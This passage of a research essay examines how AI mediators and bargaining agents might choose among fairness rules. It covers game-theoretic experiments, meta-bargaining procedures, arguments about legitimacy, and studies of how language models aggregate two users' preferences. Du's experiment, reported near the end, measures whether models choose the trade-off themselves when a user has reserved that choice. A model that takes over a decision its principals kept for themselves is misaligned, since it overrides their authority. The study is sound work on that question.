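| After the release, old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
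| After the release, new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, Alice would use the new model and the division would become less equal. The regulator therefore switches to rules that give both sides complete information. Neither side then wants the new model, but Alice is 0.03 better off than before the release and Bob is 0.04 worse off.

The simulations compared outcomes before and after a new model was released more than 50,000 times. In many cases, one side gained and the other lost, and up to about three in ten of those cases were Poisoned Apples, depending on the type of game and the regulator's goal. The effect became more common when the regulator could ban a few models, because each release could then lead to a larger combined change in the rules and bans. With enough bans, the regulator could remove the new model itself, and the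 effect became rarer.

These figures depend on estimated payoffs for models that are now old, and on the assumption that both sides reach an equilibrium. They also do not show that any company has released a model for this purpose. Doing so would require the company to predict the regulator's response. But a regulator could not have protected Bob by keeping the old rules. With the new model available, he would have received 0.40 under those rules, less than the 0.46 he got after the switch.

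## What happens when the players disagree about which rule is fair

Even if a mediator knows both firms' payoffs exactly, the firms may disagree about which rule it should apply. In the standards game, firm A does best under the sum rule and firm B under the minimum rule. Each can sincerely defend its favorite as fair, A with Harsanyi's argument and B with Rawls's.

Stastny and colleagues, whose 2021 paper supplied the game's payoffs, call this normative disagreement, which they define as a difference over the principles for selecting among mutually beneficial outcomes. They represent each principle by a welfare function, a formula that scores every outcome. They worried that companies would train AI agents separately, each on its own welfare function, and that the agents would then meet.

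Whether such a difference matters depends on the game. Stastny and colleagues distinguish three kinds of game with several efficient equilibria:

| Kind of game | Efficient equilibria | Do the players want different ones? | Do impartial rules agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | (1, 1) or (1, 1) | No | No rule is needed |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | (3, 2) or (2, 3) | Yes | Yes, on a fair coin |
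| Asymmetric bargaining problem | (4, 1) or (2, 2) | Yes | No |

Earlier research on cooperation between learning agents mostly used games like the prisoner's dilemma, which have one obvious way to cooperate. In the standards game, players can cooperate by adopting X, adopting Y or taking turns.

### The 2021 experiments

Stastny and colleagues tested two learning algorithms in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the repeated standards game, and two versions of the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. In the ordinary version, an agent gets 1 for any coin it takes but loses 2 whenever a coin of its own color goes to the other agent, so both do best if each keeps to its own color. In the asymmetric version, the agents can collect some coins only by stepping on them together. Doing this every time gives the highest total payoff but favors one agent. The payoffs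 are more equal if the other agent sometimes collects a coin alone.

One algorithm, a form of tit-for-tat, works out the plan that maximizes a given welfare function, follows it, and punishes a partner that departs from it. The researchers used two welfare functions, the sum of the payoffs and that sum minus a penalty for inequality. The other algorithm, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), has no explicit welfare function. When a LOLA agent adjusts its behavior, it accounts for how the change will affect what its partner learns.

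After training agents in pairs, the researchers matched agents from different pairs. In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, they typically still cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones. LOLA agents also did worse with new partners in the repeated standards game, because some pairs had learned to adopt X and others Y. Two companies could therefore end up with incompatible agents even if neither had chosen a rule.

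The table gives the tit-for-tat agents' scores in the asymmetric Coin Game. A pair scores 1 if it does as well as possible under at least one of the two welfare functions, and 0 if cooperation breaks down completely.

| | Partner maximizes the sum | Partner penalizes inequality | Partner accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent maximizes the sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Agent penalizes inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
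| **Agent accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different welfare functions scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which function, probably because the game favors one player. If the disadvantaged player wants more equality, it collects coins alone, and a partner that maximizes the sum treats this as cheating and punishes it. If the disadvantaged player maximizes the sum itself, it leaves those coins alone and gives its partner nothing to punish. If this is right, disagreement does the most damage when each agent follows the rule that favors it. Disagreement is more harmful in the standards game. If A follows the minimum rule and B follows the sum rule, A adopts Y, B adopts X, and both get nothing.

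These agents were lookup tables and small neural networks, and each knew the other's payoffs. The researchers discarded some training runs, including ones in which agents meant to maximize total payoff learned the more equal outcome instead. The experiments show how badly agents can do when their rules clash, but they don't measure how often today's systems would clash.

### Agents that can switch rules

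Stastny and colleagues use the term "norm-adaptive" for the agents in the table that accept either welfare function. Such an agent starts with one welfare function from a list. If its partner seems to be following a different one, it picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behavior that it still regards as cheating. Making a sum-maximizing agent's partner norm-adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. In the repeated standards game, the agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no function in common.

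Flexibility has a cost. Suppose A's agent insists on the sum rule and B's agent accepts either the sum or the minimum rule. B's agent keeps switching until the two match, so they settle on X and B gets 1. Each firm would therefore like its own agent to be rigid and the other's to be flexible. Leaving out the first few mismatched rounds, the average payoffs are:

| | B's agent is rigid | B's agent is flexible |
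|---|---|---|
| **A's agent is rigid** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A's agent is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

It is not an equilibrium for both agents to be flexible, because either firm could gain by making its agent rigid. In each of the two pure equilibria, one agent is rigid and the other is flexible, so the firms still have to choose between (4, 1) and (2, 2). There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each firm makes its agent rigid with probability 1/3. Both agents are then rigid one time in nine, and when that happens they never coordinate.

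Stastny and colleagues show that this tradeoff is hard to avoid. Suppose A's agent plays its part in an equilibrium that leads to X, and B's agent does the same for Y. A's best response to B's agent is to comply with Y, so A can get at most 2 per round. Likewise, B can get at most 1. An agent designed to do better than this against a partner with a different rule is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, and others can exploit it.

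### Why more capable agents might still clash

Bargaining problems also occur in richer games than these. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a language model benchmark based on the board game Diplomacy, proves that a small version of its game has multiple efficient equilibria and that players prefer different ones. In each, the players disarm almost at once, but only one of two neighbors can have the province between them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that separately developed systems could use different decision rules without anyone intending it. Its example is one party making a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide a territory, with war if the other rejects it.

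DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published by the same organization in June 2026, describes how bargaining could fail even between agents intelligent enough to see the danger. Before they bargain, each agent can commit to a program that decides what to demand and what to do if the demands conflict. The program can take the other agent's program into account. Bargaining fails if, for example, one agent has locked in a demand for 50% of some resource and the other for 70%.

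An agent can try to avoid conflict by finding out what the other agent has committed to and demanding no more than what is left, but an agent known to do this invites a higher demand. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if the two disagree. Bob may therefore prefer to commit before he knows Alice's demand, or even to prevent himself from learning it, so that she gains nothing by committing first. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this incentive, and if Alice reasons in the same way, both may commit to demands that conflict.

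The model assumes that the agents' commitments are fully credible, that they have no private information, and that only two of them interact, so neither has to protect a reputation. It also leaves out the choices that human developers make. It is better evidence that clashes are possible than that they are likely.

Developers could reduce the risk by committing their agents to impartiality in a public document that outsiders can check, which DiGiovanni lists as one kind of partial commitment. That would rule out demands that no impartial rule supports, but it would not settle the dispute over the standards game, where both sides are already impartial. Another approach limits the damage from a clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) summarizes a result that applies when agents are sufficiently transparent to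 one another. If they all adopt certain strategies, which each plausibly has its own reasons to adopt, each gets at least as much as in the agreement it likes least. In the standards game, A would get at least 2 and B at least 1, which is much better than nothing but doesn't settle how to divide the gains from agreement.

### What a shared mediator changes

A shared mediator prevents a clash between rules by applying one rule to both firms. If A's agent follows the sum rule and B's agent follows the minimum rule, the firms get (0, 0). A mediator gives them (4, 1) if it uses the sum rule and (2, 2) if it uses the minimum rule. Both firms prefer either result to (0, 0), so even the firm that doesn't get its preferred rule has reason to accept the mediator.

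The mediator's choice of rule settles what the players do, but they can still disagree about which rule is fair. If the mediator uses the sum rule, B adopts X because A will, even though B still believes the rule is unfair. The mediator works just as well whether or not B is right, so B's compliance is not evidence that B accepts the rule.

Designers also disagree about which rule to build in. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, mostly maximize the sum of the payoffs, which they say is for simplicity. They point out that a mediator could instead maximize the product of the payoffs or minimize the squared difference between them, and that computers could still find the best plan efficiently. In the standards game, maximizing the sum gives p = 1, maximizing the product gives p = 1/2, and minimizing the squared difference gives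 p = 0. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) proposes the Nash solution as the standard for AI intermediaries. It warns that models trained on records of past negotiations reproduce the power inequalities in those records. If the firms use mediators from different designers, the mediators can clash just as the firms' own agents did.

### A rule for choosing the rule

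The firms could try to bargain over the rule before they use the mediator, but they might also disagree about how to reach agreement. This is a regress, because each method for settling the dispute needs another method to justify it.

In the standards game, agreeing on a rule is no easier than agreeing on p. Suppose the firms choose between the sum rule and the minimum rule, or a lottery over the two. The sum rule leads to (4, 1), the minimum rule leads to (2, 2), and the lotteries fill in the line between them, so the firms face the same efficient payoffs as before. Someone who applies either rule to this choice will pick that same rule. With the usual fallback, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss between the two, which again means p = 1/2. Each principle leads to the same outcome as before, so people who disagreed about p will disagree about the rule in the same way.

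Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate together about the conditions a good rule should meet. That could help two parties who had not thought the matter through. But according to the paper's summary, each of the three bargaining solutions lacks a condition that the other two meet, so the agents would still have to agree on which condition to give up.

### Excluding unreasonable outcomes

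Players who can't agree on a rule may still agree to exclude some outcomes. In the earlier game with efficient equilibria of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would choose (1, 11). If the players keep only the efficient outcomes between those chosen by the sum rule and the minimum rule, B's payoff can vary only between 10 and 10.3, and A's between 10.3 and 15. The players still disagree, but B has much less at stake.

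In the standards game, this test doesn't exclude any outcome on the efficient line. It also requires a common scale for both players' payoffs. If B's payoffs in the other game were 20 times larger, the equilibria would give payoffs of (15, 200) and (1, 220), and the sum rule would select the second. A player who wants to keep an outcome under consideration can therefore dispute the scale instead of the rule.

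### Compromises and lotteries

A compromise between two formulas need not produce a compromise between their outcomes. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, mentions a family of rules, the generalized Gini rules, that mix the sum rule with the egalitarian one. For two players, such a rule can give the lower payoff a weight α of at least 1/2 and the higher payoff a weight of 1 − α. In the standards game, the mediator then maximizes

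α(2 − p) + (1 − α)(2 + 2p) = 2 + (2 − 3α)p.

The result is p = 1 if α is below 2/3 and p = 0 if α is above 2/3. The firms could negotiate over α at length and still end up at one of these extremes.

The firms could instead average the outcomes of different rules. The six rules discussed so far give p = 1 (sum), 0 (minimum), 0 (difference), 1/2 (Nash), 1/2 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) and 2/9 (egalitarian). The last three use the mixed equilibrium as the fallback. The average is about 0.37, but it rises to about 0.44 without the difference rule, which has the weakest case, so each firm would argue about which rules to include.

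If each firm nominates one rule and a coin flip decides between them, each will nominate the rule that favors it most, and the result is again p = 1/2. This is a workable compromise, but the firms' reasons for thinking a rule fair no longer affect the outcome. A firm that nominates a moderate rule because it thinks that rule is fair does worse than one that nominates an extreme rule.

A debate might do better if the agents can change each other's minds. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had language models debate how to allocate scarce hospital resources over three rounds. In one set of eight patients, five needed intensive care but only three beds were available. One agent followed an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's theory, while the other had either no framework or instructions to favor certain demographic groups. Their final allocation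 could meet fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone. But the experiment did not pair two agents with different reasonable frameworks, so it provides little evidence about firms A and B. Even agents told to follow a framework did not follow it consistently.

### Bargaining over solution concepts

Economists have studied games in which the players' moves are bargaining rules. Kıbrıs describes the best-known version, from van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), in which each player declares a rule. If the two rules recommend different outcomes, the procedure removes every outcome that would give a player more than that player's own rule asked for. The players then apply their rules to the remaining outcomes, and the process repeats. For a large class of rules, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to declare the Nash bargaining solution.

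This looks like a way out of the regress, since the players end up choosing the same rule for selfish reasons. To see what drives the result, suppose A could earn 2 from other partners, so that the Nash solution gives p = 2/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives p = 4/7. If A declares the Nash solution and B declares the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the procedure limits A to 3.33 and B to 1.43.

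The Nash solution still gives p = 2/3, because that plan remains available and removing other plans doesn't change the solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on each firm's highest possible payoff, and the new limits reduce B's largest possible gain by a greater proportion than A's. Its value of p therefore rises from 0.57 to 0.62, then to 0.65, and eventually to 2/3, so B gains nothing by declaring the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

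The Nash solution wins because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected. Someone who shares their objection has no reason to accept a procedure that favors solutions satisfying that condition. Whoever picks the procedure in effect picks the rule, because other procedures produce other winners. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2002) discusses a variant by Chun in which the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution wins, and *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's procedure so that the egalitarian solution wins.

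Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that van Damme's procedure can produce inefficient outcomes and proposed a repair. The procedure also fails for the two rules at the center of the firms' dispute. If A declares the sum rule and B declares the minimum rule, A asks for 4 and B asks for 2. These are already their highest possible payoffs on the efficient line, so the limits remove no efficient plan, and both firms repeat their demands forever. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, designed a different game that allows every bargaining solution and any number of players, and its result also supports the Nash solution. Players can then declare any rule, but they still have to agree to play that game rather than one that favors another solution.

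*A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) instead has the players improve the fallback step by step until they reach an efficient outcome. A simple version would take the lower of the two payoffs that the rival rules assign to each firm as the new fallback, then apply both rules again. If A proposes the Nash solution and B proposes the egalitarian solution, p starts at 1/2 under A's rule and 2/9 under B's. After one step the values are 0.36 and 0.31, and they converge to 1/3.

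If A proposes the sum rule instead, that rule's recommendation stays at p = 1 whatever the fallback is, while the egalitarian recommendation gradually rises to 1, and A gets 4. As with the simulated agents, the rigid side gains at the expense of the flexible one.

A designer could also consider what people tend to prefer. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) notes that the Nash solution tends to respond more strongly to a player's bargaining advantage, and cites experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the example above, this would favor 4/7 over 2/3. But the evidence is limited, and a majority's preference would not give a firm that disagreed a reason to give way.

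### Agreeing before anyone knows its position

The most promising approach is for the firms to choose one rule for many future decisions before they know who will benefit from each. Let h be the share of decisions in which a firm expects to be in A's position, with the other firm in B's. Its expected payoff per decision is

h(2 + 2p) + (1 − h)(2 − p) = 2 + (3h − 1)p.

The firm wants p as high as possible if h is above 1/3 and as low as possible if h is below 1/3. The other firm's share is 1 − h, so if h is between 1/3 and 2/3, both firms want p = 1 and agree on the sum rule without bargaining. They don't have to be completely ignorant of their future positions or expect equal treatment. Each firm only has to compare its own payoffs in the two positions, not its payoffs with the other firm's.

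The number of decisions matters too. Suppose a firm is equally likely to be in either position in each decision. The sum rule gives it 2.5 per decision on average, but an unlucky firm might get less than the 2 that the minimum rule would guarantee. The chance of falling short is 50% for a single decision, about 17% over ten decisions, and less than 0.1% over a hundred. A cautious firm might reasonably refuse the sum rule for one large decision and accept it for a long series of small ones. The choice between Harsanyi's reasoning and Rawls's matters less in a long series, because few firms would end up badly off.

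The agreement breaks down if each firm usually stays in the same position. A firm that expects to be in A's position 90% of the time wants p = 1, and the other wants p = 0, just as in a single game. This could easily happen if one firm is much larger or makes products that suit one kind of standard. The firms also have to keep to the agreement after a run of bad luck, when the loser has a reason to ask for a new rule. A mediator that takes on new customers cannot assume they will accept the original agreement, since a firm that joins later may already know which position it will usually occupy.

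## Who may choose the rule, and what would make the choice legitimate

Even if the designer thinks carefully, sets p = 1/2, and is right that this is fair, Firm B can still ask what entitled the designer to decide. The legitimacy of a decision depends on who makes it and how, as well as on what they decide.

### A fair result and a right to decide

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) distinguishes three things that people with power may have to justify: their decision, the way they reached it, and their authority to make it. What the paper calls a "mere justification" explains only why an act was permissible or impermissible, not how they reached the decision or why they had the authority to make it.

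In the standards game, p could be 1/2 because the firms negotiated it, because the designer set it without telling them, or because an engineer at firm A broke into the mediator and raised it from 0.3. The firms' expected payoffs are 3 and 1.5 in all three cases, so a rule based only on payoffs would treat the cases alike. But B has no complaint if the firms negotiated p, an arguable one if the designer set it without telling them, and an obvious one if A's engineer changed it.

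*Automatic Authorities* (2024) applies the same distinction to digital platforms that had to weigh competing values in a decision. The paper argues that even if the platforms weighed those values correctly, it is deeply counterintuitive that they had the authority to decide, when democracies have public health authorities. People cannot govern themselves collectively if those who exercise power over them lack the authority to do so.

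That argument would be too strong for a tool that helps two firms pick a file format. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* considers the objection that few AI systems have enough power to raise such demands. Whether this objection applies to a mediator probably depends on the stakes and on how easily the principals can leave. Leaving is often difficult once everyone else uses the same mediator.

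### From a fair rule to a right to impose it

A designer might defend a selection rule as follows:

1. The rule is fair.
2. Everyone ought to accept a fair rule.
3. If everyone ought to accept a rule, its designer may impose it.

The first premise could mean that the rule is the only fair one or one of several fair ones. The first reading is hard to defend in the standards game, where there are serious arguments for both the sum rule and the minimum rule, and the two lead to opposite results. The second reading makes the first premise easier to satisfy but undermines the second premise. If both rules are fair, B cannot have a duty to accept both at once, and B makes no obvious mistake by preferring the minimum rule.

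A weaker version of the second premise is more plausible. The firms ought to accept some fair rule if the alternative is to mismatch five times in nine. This gives B a reason to follow whichever fair rule becomes established, even if B would have picked another, but it leaves open who may establish the rule.

The third premise is the weakest. People often ought to do things that nobody may force on them. You might have a duty to give to charity, but a stranger who knows this may not take the money from your bank account. The premise would also authorize too many people. If one designer has built in the sum rule and another the minimum rule, and everyone ought to accept both, then both designers may impose their rules on the same two firms, even though it is impossible to impose both.

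The designer has a better argument from necessity, since a mediator cannot run without some p, and whoever builds it must put in a value or let training produce one. That is a good reason for the designer to set a starting value, but not to keep control of it. The designer could publish p and let the firms change it by agreement.

Fairness still matters when someone has the right to choose. An arbitrator appointed by the firms has the authority to set p, but misuses it by setting p = 1 as a favor to a friend at firm A.

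### What could give someone the right to set p

Actual consent is the most familiar basis for legitimacy. If both firms know that p is 0.8 and freely agree to it, neither can easily complain later. But B does better with the mediator than without it at every p, so signing up shows only that B wants a mediator, not that it accepts the value of p. David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea.

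B can consent to p itself only if it can refuse a value of p without losing the mediator. For example, the mediator could alternate between X and Y until both firms signed something else. But alternating is efficient, so any other p would make one firm worse off, and that firm would refuse to sign. The designer would then have set p = 1/2 by choosing the interim arrangement. If refusing instead means having no mediator, A can insist on p = 1, and B may sign because it would get 1 rather than the 2/3 it expects otherwise. Consent can support whatever value the firms sign, but their bargaining power affects which value that is.

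This may be acceptable between two companies with lawyers. It is less acceptable for people who need the mediator to find a home or get shifts at work, and who will probably accept its terms without reading them. Consent also covers only the rule that was agreed to, so if the designer replaces the underlying model and the new one divides the gains differently, the principals have not meaningfully agreed to the new division.

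The choice might also be legitimate if it comes from a procedure that the firms accepted before they knew its result. People who lose a coin toss or an election often regard the result as binding. The firms could toss a coin once to choose between always X and always Y, or each could propose a value of p and let an arbitrator pick one of the two.

Voting is less promising. Two firms tie whenever they disagree. If five firms must adopt a common standard, three with A's payoffs and two with B's, majority rule selects X every time, and the two minority firms always get 1 each. The five could instead draw one firm at random for each decision and adopt its favorite. X would then be chosen with probability p = 3/5, giving expected payoffs of 3.2 for each majority firm and 1.4 for each minority firm.

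Both procedures treat the five firms equally but divide the gains differently. Firms that foresee the difference will disagree about the procedure much as they disagreed about p, so the regress of rules recurs. Still, a procedure can have merits that don't depend on who wins. If it is quick and hard to rig, and the firms can reopen the matter after a year, a firm that dislikes the result may have good reason to accept it.

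The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a third ground in his service conception of authority. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), a paper on legitimacy in automated decision systems, cites it. On Raz's account, someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by relying on your own judgment. An example is a patient who takes the medicine a good doctor prescribes. The directives should rest on your own reasons and, once given, they replace your weighing of those reasons.

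This account fits coordination well. Firms A and B both have a strong reason to match, and they match more reliably by following the mediator than by using their own judgment. When B hears "X", it should therefore adopt X this time without reconsidering, because the firms will mismatch if each reconsiders. B can follow the advice and still argue that p should be lower next year.

But following the mediator is better for both firms at every p from 0 to 1. Raz's condition therefore supports having a coordinator but doesn't determine how it should divide the gains. It does rule out some values of p if the firms have good alternatives. In the earlier example where A could earn 2.5 elsewhere and B could earn 1.25, a mediator with p = 0.9 would have no authority over B, because it would give B only 1.1.

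B might reply that it would do better still with a mediator that used p = 0, but that is true only if A followed the same mediator. A coordinator can help only people whom others expect to follow it, so on Raz's account an established mediator has an advantage over a fairer one that nobody uses. Raz later added the condition that acting on the right reasons must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. That is probably easy to satisfy when companies choose a technical standard, but it is harder when people are choosing where to live or which school their children will attend.

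### Designers, principals and public authorities

The designer has practical advantages in choosing the rule because it can compare results across many disputes and test a rule before using it. But it has its own interests, and the principals may not be able to tell whether it acts on them. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* notes that patients in a well-functioning healthcare system have good reason to trust their doctors without checking every decision, partly because their interests are aligned. Similarly, A and B can both trust an honest mediator to avoid mismatches, but they cannot both trust it to share their interests about p, because those interests conflict.

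The principals have the strongest claim to choose the rule if they can agree on one, because they live with the result and nobody else has to compare their payoffs. They could also agree on a procedure and leave the designer to carry it out. Their claim is weaker if one of them has far more bargaining power, or if their agreement affects people who had no part in it.

A public authority can represent those other people and can bind firms that would never agree. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old system considered time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a patient could expect. Critics asked whether it discriminated against the elderly, recognized differences in medical urgency, and treated demographic groups fairly. The revision took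 20 years and included public consultations and many rounds of feedback. The new algorithm weighed ten variables, and doctors' and patients' groups widely praised the change.

Few disputes over technical standards could wait that long. But a regulator could let the firms choose the value of p and require designers to publish it, or to get every principal's approval before changing it.

### OpenAI's rules for conflicting instructions

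AI companies already publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which each instruction from OpenAI, developers or users has an authority level, which the model uses to resolve conflicts. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

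Suppose a company builds the firms' mediator on such a model. As the developer, it could instruct the model to use p = 1/2, and this would normally override a request from A to use p = 1. If the developer gives no instruction and A and B are both ordinary users, a ranking of OpenAI, developers and users doesn't determine whose request the model should follow, because both requests have the same level.

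The update also added guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. That could help a model discover that A wants X and B wants Y, but the model would still have to divide the gains, which is difficult when two users have equal standing and incompatible interests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regards the new version as similar in practice to the old one. He complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of its new examples, so they help little with difficult cases.

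### What models do when nobody assigns the choice

Besides written rules, the models' behavior is evidence about who chooses. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested whether language models choose the rule themselves. Two users had to pick one of five options together, and the model saw how each had rated every option. Du compared the model's recommendation with the options that the sum rule and the minimum rule would select from those ratings.

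One set of ratings shows how the rules can conflict.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D | Option E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The sum rule selects option C, which the first user rates 1 and the second rates 9. The minimum rule selects D, which both rate 4. As in the standards game, the option with the higher total is less equal.

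Du used 1,000 sets of random ratings and 1,000 sets of real film ratings from the MovieLens database. In 600 of each, the two rules selected different options. Du tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on every set under three conditions, which produced 18,000 responses. In the first condition, the prompt only requested a joint recommendation. In the second, the user reserved the choice of how to trade off the preferences and told the model to check with the user before recommending anything if reasonable approaches gave different results. In the third, the user authorized the model to pick a reasonable approach and explain it briefly.

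The table shows how often the models recommended a single option when the two rules conflicted.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody assigned the choice | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| The user kept the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| The user delegated the choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 0.08% is one response out of 1,200. When the user kept the choice, the models almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to decide. They were still willing to make a recommendation when both users had the same favorite, which GPT recommended every time, Claude 98.5% of the time and Qwen 82.8% of the time.

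The models behaved less alike when the users had different favorites but the two rules agreed. In these cases, if the user had kept the choice, GPT made a recommendation 1.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude and 20.3% for Qwen. Either recommending or not recommending can be reasonable, because a third rule might have selected something else.

The models also differed in what they chose. The next table gives the percentage of recommendations that matched the sum rule in cases where the rules conflicted. Nearly all the other recommendations in those cases matched the minimum rule.

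| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassigned, random ratings | 95.5 | 43.9 | 59.2 |
| Unassigned, film ratings | 55.6 | 26.9 | 60.9 |
| Delegated, random ratings | 79.2 | 52.8 | 81.0 |
| Delegated, film ratings | 58.3 | 40.5 | 86.0 |

Delegation moved Claude and Qwen toward the sum rule with both random and film ratings. It moved GPT away from the sum rule with random ratings and made no reliable difference with film ratings. All three models applied both rules perfectly in 1,500 trials where they were told which one to use, so inability to apply the rules does not explain these differences.

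Du did not test the standards game, so applying the results to it gives only a rough estimate. If a mediator follows the sum rule with probability s and the minimum rule otherwise, then p = s. If s is each model's share for delegated film ratings, Qwen would give the firms expected payoffs of 3.72 and 1.14, and Claude would give them 2.81 and about 1.60. The firms would in effect choose p by choosing a model, perhaps without knowing it.

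The individual models did not follow stable rules either. When Du repeated an identical prompt, the selected option changed in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 20.4% for Claude and 10.0% for Qwen. When the same ratings described restaurants instead of abstract options, GPT's choice changed in 15.2% of cases and Qwen's in 17.6%, while Claude's changed about as often as before. A firm that agrees to let a model "choose a reasonable approach" therefore cannot know which approach it has agreed to.

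People who ask where to have dinner usually want an answer, and would find it tiresome if a model always asked how to weigh their preferences, so the models did not necessarily take authority that nobody had given them. The case for asking is stronger when the stakes are high, but Du's prompts did not vary the stakes. The other two conditions gave explicit instructions, so they show that the models follow instructions about who has authority, but not that they can work out who should have it.

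Each prompt in the experiment came from only one of the two users, so a model that returned the choice returned it to that user alone. If a mediator for the standards game asked only firm A which rule to use, A would pick the sum rule and get p = 1. The mediator would have to ask both firms and would need some way to proceed if they disagreed, a difficulty the experiment leaves out.

### Models that vote on their mediator

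Principals can also choose the mediator itself. Tewolde and colleagues tested this in CoopEval, where six language models played four games in which each player is tempted to act selfishly: the prisoner's dilemma; a traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other; a public goods game, in which three players may contribute to a shared pool; and a trust game, in which one player may invest with another who may keep the returns. The researchers told every model to maximize its own points.

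In the version with mediation, each player first proposed a mediator by listing the action the mediator would take for each possible number of delegators. The players then held the approval vote described earlier. After seeing the winning proposal, each player decided whether to delegate or act independently.

| Game | Payoff if all defect | Average without a mediator | Average with a mediator | Payoff if all cooperate |
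|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 2 | 2.19 | 4.00 | 5 |
| Public goods | 1 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| Trust | 4 | 4.56 | 8.83 | 10 |

On a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates, the average rose from 0.07 to 0.70. Much of the remaining gap came from weaker models. GPT-4o averaged only 0.24 with a mediator, and it and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate to the winning design. In a simulated population whose users gradually switched to more successful models, the average reached 1.00 with mediation and fell to 0.02 without any mechanism.

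The models unanimously approved at least one proposal in 70% to 90% of cases, whether they were proposing mediators or payment contracts, except for mediators in the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate.

These votes provide little evidence about choosing p, because CoopEval's mediators must take the same action for everyone who delegates. In all four games, players who all take the same action get equal payoffs. In the trust game, for example, the mediator can give two delegators (10, 10) or (4, 4), and both prefer the first. A CoopEval mediator cannot implement the unequal plans available in the prisoner's dilemma, such as having A defect while B cooperates. The models were therefore voting on whether to cooperate and how to deter defection, not on how to share the gains.

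In the standards game, the same format would let a mediator choose X for both firms or Y for both, but not a mixture of the two. Firm A would propose X and firm B would propose Y. In CoopEval, the models almost never mentioned concern about unequal payoffs in their reasoning, which is unsurprising given their instructions and the games they played. CoopEval did not test whether models could agree on an unequal division by voting.

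### The Habermas Machine

Another approach is to look for a proposal that the principals will endorse before anyone acts on it. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in 2024, does this for political opinions. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who emphasized communication as the route to mutual understanding. Tessler and colleagues describe how it works:

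1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model generates a set of candidate statements, for example 32, that try to express common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. A ranked voting method combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winner or a few of the top candidates.
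5. The members write critiques, and the system generates and ranks revised statements in the same way.

In the experiments, participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterward. The simulated election contributed most to this success. The statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers after the first round, but gave the minority more than its proportional weight after the critiques. This shift in influence came from how the system handled critiques, and whether it is a fault depends on one's view of minorities' claims.

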